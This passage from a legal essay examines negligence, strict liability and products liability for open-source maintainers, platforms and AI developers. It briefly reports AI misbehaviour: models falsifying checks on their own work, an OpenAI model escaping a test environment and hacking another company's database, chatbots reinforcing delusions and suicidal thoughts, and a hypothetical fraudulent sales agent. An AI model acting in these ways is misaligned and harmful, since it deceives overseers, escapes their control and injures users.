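Choi would hold people who donate code to a standard of either professional negligence or gross negligence. He leans towards professional negligence because he thinks skilled maintainers are scarce and experts disagree about what makes a contribution safe, which makes code resemble blood. Lawmakers who worry more about discouraging volunteers could choose gross negligence, which would apply only to obvious worst practices. He expects the risk of liability to drive out casual amateurs and make dedicated maintainers more professional.

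Neither standard would have helped much with XZ Utils. Nobody knows who JiaT75 was, and Collin gave control to a contributor who had done good work for more than a year. If other maintainers commonly do the same, he met the professional standard. The economic loss rule would also hinder claims by users who lose only money, because they are not the maintainer's clients.

Choi's proposed duties for "code banks", the platforms that host open-source projects, fit the case better. The largest is Microsoft's GitHub. He suggests that platforms verify contributors' identities, scan code for known flaws and warn users when a project is at risk of abandonment. Once a project becomes critical, the platform might have to make sure it has more than one maintainer. More than 60% of projects depend on one or two developers, and about 18% stop being maintained each year. A second trusted maintainer could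 have helped Collin resist the pressure. An identity check might have stopped an amateur attacker, though a well-funded group can obtain false identity documents.

Platforms would defend themselves with Section 230, a federal law that protects them from most claims over what their users post. Courts have begun to allow claims about a platform's own design, starting with a case about a Snapchat feature that encouraged drivers to speed. But they still mostly reject claims that a platform should have verified its users' identity or age, and Choi would begin with verification. He argues that a site distributing working code is closer to a supplier of regulated goods than to a bulletin board, but admits the question remains open.

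Another objection is constitutional, because source code is text and publishing it can be a form of speech. American courts accept this but give code little protection when the government regulates what the code does rather than the ideas it expresses. Choi would exempt code that researchers publish to explain or test their work, preferably on separate sites where nobody could mistake it for a finished product. The exemption could lapse if the code came into wide use. TinyImages, an image collection from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began as an academic project and became a standard resource for training image-recognition systems. Its creators withdrew it in 2020 after discovering serious flaws.

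### Open-weight AI models

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) applies the argument to AI models that developers release to the public. He argues that liability should not depend on how open a model is, because the supposed immunity for open source rests, in his view, on the discredited idea that charities are not liable for harm they cause. Critics of these releases have mostly disputed whether the models deserve the name "open source", assuming that the label brings immunity, and Choi considers that dispute irrelevant.

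His case is stronger here than it was for hobbyists. The developer of a large open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) is often a company with money, lawyers and its own reasons for giving the model away. Few people would feel as uneasy about suing it as about suing Collin. The developer also cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so care before release matters more than it does for a program its maintainers can patch.

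The other elements of a claim may be harder to prove. If a user retrains an open-weight model and removes its safeguards, the developer will argue that the user caused any resulting harm. A court would have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen the change and what precautions it could have taken before release.

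## Which standard of care for AI developers

In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi takes the three-part test he used for software developers, which considers judgment, unavoidable harm and social need, and applies it to AI modelers, the people who design, train and test machine-learning models. He finds a weaker case for treating modelers as professionals than for treating software developers that way, and for now he would hold modelers strictly liable.

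### Writing a program and fitting a model

Developers of conventional software decide what a program should do, then design, write and test it. Every line serves a purpose they chose, and the control paths multiply as they add code. Choi calls this top-down work. AI modelers work from the bottom up, choosing a model's general form and letting an algorithm fit it to data.

Suppose a modeler wants software that can tell cats from dogs in photographs. The modeler collects labelled pictures and picks a network, which consists of simple units arranged in layers, with a number called a weight on each connection between units. The network produces a guess for each picture, and a loss function measures how wrong the guess is. The learning algorithm works backwards through the layers, changing each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough pictures, the weights capture the difference between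 cats and dogs, although nobody has written a rule about ears or whiskers. If the results are poor, the modeler changes the settings or the data and trains the network again, writing very little new code.

A court would therefore have fewer human decisions to examine. When Choi wrote, PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, offered 21 ready-made loss functions, and modelers mostly relied on a few of them. The settings that control how fast a model learns are harder to choose. No theory predicts the best values, and testing them all is impractical, so modelers use trial and error. But they broadly agree on the ranges that work, and they increasingly use automatic methods to find the values.

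Working with data leaves more room for mistakes. Workers may label pictures wrongly, or a set of faces may include too few dark-skinned people. A modeler who is short of examples may make new ones by rotating or altering old ones, which can introduce errors. Choi considers much of this work routine and hopes certified datasets and standard labelling schemes will remove some of the guesswork.

Choi also considers AI testing far more orderly than software testing. Modelers usually keep between a fifth and a half of their data out of training and test the finished model on it. If a tumour detector finds 90 of the 100 tumours in the test scans and raises 30 false alarms, its recall (the share of real tumours it finds) is 90%, and its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) is 90/120, or 75%. A jury could compare those figures with a rival detector's. Testing a sample of inputs is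 also more informative for a neural network than for ordinary code, because the network represents a continuous function, so similar inputs should usually give similar outputs.

Choi acknowledges that models often do worse in use than in tests, and newer research shows how much an ordinary score can hide. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 easy questions, arranged in families of four close variants, and ran each question six times. Suppose a model answers one question correctly five times out of six. Its ordinary score is 83%. The chance that four answers picked from those six are all correct is

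C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15, or about 33%.

If the model does equally well on all four variants, the chance that all sixteen answers are correct is (1/3)⁴, or about 1%.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged 85.8% on the sixteen-answer measure. People working alone without a calculator answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, typically in about a minute, though they tried each question only once. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, so the scores do not measure how often models fail in everyday use.

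The study supports Choi's belief that experts can measure a model's reliability. It also suggests that a plaintiff should ask whether the developer checked the model for consistency or only checked that it was usually right. Choi's argument from continuity looks weaker, since a model can solve one problem and fail a nearly identical one.

Choi's short list of choices is also out of date. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains that after the first round of training, developers now improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and add safeguards against misuse. They then decide whether to publish the weights, keep them private or give trusted users early access. These decisions can go badly wrong. Ramakrishnan quotes a May 2026 report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates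 AI systems, warned that flawed automatic graders can reward a model for cheating. Companies told METR that their models had falsified checks on their own work.

Experts still disagree about when it is safe to publish a model's weights, though they may agree about loss functions. Under Choi's test, customary care would therefore be the better standard for decisions about release and safeguards, even if ordinary reasonable care suits the routine parts of training. Models now also write conventional software, which has just as many untested control paths as software written by people.

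### Harm from competent work

Choi sorts AI harms by how they come about, and by whether the model gets the world wrong or reproduces a real pattern that is itself harmful. His examples are:

| | Incorrect output | Harmful pattern repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Driverless-car collisions | Recommendation algorithms |
| Intent | Deepfake pornography | Discriminatory profiling |
| Foreseeable misuse | Adversarial attacks | Plagiarism |

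Some errors are unavoidable because a model only approximates the world. A medical system trained in a rich hospital may fail in a poor one, and any model goes out of date. Better accuracy would not prevent the harms in the right-hand column. For example, a credit score may correctly predict who will repay a loan and still deepen the inequality that the prediction reflects.

Choi concludes that even competent modelers will cause harm, which favours a customary standard of care. That conclusion fits accidents best. It fits less well when someone builds an app to make fake pornography of real people, because the harm does not come from a difficult professional judgment that turned out badly.

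Misuse is the most contested category. In an adversarial attack, someone feeds a model inputs designed to make it fail. Choi expects plaintiffs to struggle to prove that the developer could have foreseen and prevented the particular attack. The same problem arises when a user commits a crime. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

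Choi finds it much less persuasive when a developer instead blames the model, on the ground that nobody could have predicted what it did. In his Lawfare essay of September 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, he argues that a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls is responsible for doing so. As in other negligence cases, it is enough that the developer should have foreseen the general nature of the harm. California has since adopted a similar position in a 2025 law that, according to Ramakrishnan, bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability.

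### The comparison with early aviation

In 1938 the First Restatement of Torts classed flying as "ultrahazardous", which meant strict liability. It gave three reasons: pilots could not control aeroplanes as reliably as drivers controlled cars, an aeroplane out of control was likely to do serious harm, and aviation was not yet "either a common or an essential means of transportation". Choi points out that these reasons match the three parts of his test. The law made the industry pay for its crashes even though everyone could see the promise of air travel. By 1951, according to a law review, strict liability for airlines was disappearing as flying became safer and better established.

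Choi thinks AI in 2024 was at a similar early stage. Its practitioners exercised judgment and could cause serious harm, but society could still manage without them. Prominent researchers were asking for a slowdown, and he doubts that courts should defer to an occupation whose leaders say it cannot govern itself. He would therefore have courts start with strict liability. Once AI becomes an ordinary part of life, he would have them move to customary care where experts disagree and reasonable care where they agree.

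By October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reporting 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. AI is therefore common, which might be enough to end the comparison with early aviation, since the Restatement's wording is "common *or* essential." Choi's own test is harder to pass because it depends on whether people would suffer without the service. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot could go back to writing them, but a power company that uses AI to find security flaws before attackers do may have no good substitute. Anthropic gave one powerful model to operators of critical infrastructure, among others, before releasing it more widely. Ramakrishnan explains that such early access lets defenders repair flaws before attackers can use the same model.

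Social need may therefore vary from one use to another, and Choi gives little guidance on measuring it. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, calls his treatment of this factor "slightly perfunctory". She also asks when a service becomes "essential" and what happens if a judge answers too early. Juries decide most vague questions in negligence cases, but a judge chooses the standard of care, and later courts may feel bound by the choice. She suggests courts could apply different standards to different decisions, as they already do in medicine, where, for instance, a pharmacist who fills a prescription with the wrong drug may face the ordinary standard.

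### Strict liability or fault

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi begins with strict liability and expects courts to abandon it. In his Lawfare essay, published later the same year, he begins with negligence because it makes courts look at the people who build AI. He calls customary care "arguably" the better fit, since practices are changing quickly and no single standard of reasonableness would suit every company and use.

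Much of this is a difference in emphasis. Both texts argue that courts should examine human decisions, and both reserve customary care for matters on which experts disagree. The essay also says that anyone who thinks AI is not ready for public release should still prefer strict liability. It can therefore be read as explaining how negligence would work once a court has chosen it, while the article explains when a court should choose it. But the essay bases its case for customary care on disagreement and rapid change, while the article also requires social need. AI modelers in 2024 would have failed the article's test, so the two texts do not guide courts in quite the same way.

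Crootof agrees that strict liability is the better rule in the near term. She writes in Jotwell that harm has already occurred, and that the public pays for it if AI companies do not. In March 2023 OpenAI published an account of the risks it had identified and its efforts to reduce them. Under a reasonable care standard, a jury could find those efforts inadequate or decide that the company should have released its technology less widely. Under a customary care standard, OpenAI could reply that it had done more than most of its competitors, so a young industry with weak habits would be setting its own standard.

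Choi responds that strict liability improves safety only if developers know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. Otherwise it only penalises them. It would still compensate the victim, which matters to Crootof, but it is difficult to apply to misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. If strict liability covered all misuse, the developer would have to pay for the theft. He fears that developers would respond by withholding useful abilities, since they would pay for the misuse but receive only part of the benefit to everyone else. The aviation comparison does not help here, because an aeroplane can crash into a house without anyone committing a crime.

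### Products liability and malfunctions

Products liability would spare injured people some of the work of proving carelessness. Choi doubts that it fits AI, because teams keep managing and changing an AI service after its release. He also fears that a rule about finished products would encourage companies to hand a model to users and disclaim responsibility for whatever happens next.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has a good answer to the point about constant change. Her article *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) starts from medical devices, some of which already contain software that changes as it learns. Device makers face both federal regulation and product lawsuits, and she argues the two work well together because lawsuits uncover dangers that regulators can address. Products liability also helps plaintiffs who cannot see inside the manufacturing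 process. A California judge made that argument about an exploding soft-drink bottle in 1944, and it applies even better to a neural network. According to Ramakrishnan, Sharkey's forthcoming article with Kenneth Abraham, *Untangling AI Liability*, assigns some harms to products liability or strict liability, others to negligence, and some to no liability.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it covers more situations. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into another company's database. Products liability generally applies to things that a company sells or distributes, so it would be hard to apply to a model that was still inside the laboratory. In a negligence case, a court could consider whether OpenAI had contained the model carefully enough. Negligence also has gaps. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the economic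 loss rule will usually defeat the customer's negligence claim. Ramakrishnan would close this gap by recognising a duty to take care that AI agents do not do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove. Suppose a chatbot tells a psychotic user that his mother really is plotting to kill him, and he kills her. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, the family could take the case to a jury based on the chatbot's behaviour alone, without an expert on how the developer trained or tested it. The jury could infer carelessness but would not have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, that violates society's clear expectations of safety, or that contradicts the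 developer's own intentions.

The malfunction rule is attractive for extreme cases, because under customary care the family would normally have to pay for expert evidence. Choi would let juries condemn obviously unacceptable practices without an expert, but the family would still have to discover what the practices were. The malfunction rule also risks the hindsight he has warned about since *Crashworthy Code*. The best models in *Humanity's First Exam* sometimes failed questions that they usually answered correctly, so one bad answer is weak evidence of how carefully a developer built the model. A court would need to limit the rule to behaviour so dangerous that a careful developer would have made special efforts to prevent it.

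### Statutes and rulings since 2024

In his essay, Choi welcomed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill three days after the essay appeared. In 2025 the state enacted SB 53, which requires the leading developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. Ramakrishnan notes that, according to the law's findings, safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but those words are much weaker than the duty in SB 1047.

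SB 53 may still help plaintiffs indirectly. Once developers have written down their safety practices, an expert witness can compare one company's conduct with its own framework and with its rivals'. Those comparisons would be useful evidence of custom, but they would share the weakness Choi found in NIST's frameworks, since a company that writes its own rules can make them easy to follow.

The leading ruling on an AI developer's liability came from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the Character.AI chatbot app, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".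 She also held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care. The ruling is therefore compatible with both Sharkey's approach and Choi's.

The ruling did not decide whether the companies had been careless, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided the question. The law professor Eric Goldman warned on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

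A later verdict against social media companies suggests that plaintiffs can win without relying on products liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to extend products liability to them.

The choice of standard could matter a great deal in twelve lawsuits against OpenAI that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. Proof that the testing matched accepted practice would protect OpenAI under customary care, but not necessarily under reasonable care.

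Judges who have to choose a standard of care may eventually get some guidance from the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements. In 2024 it began a project to draft principles of civil liability for AI, and Choi is one of the advisers. The principles will not bind any court.
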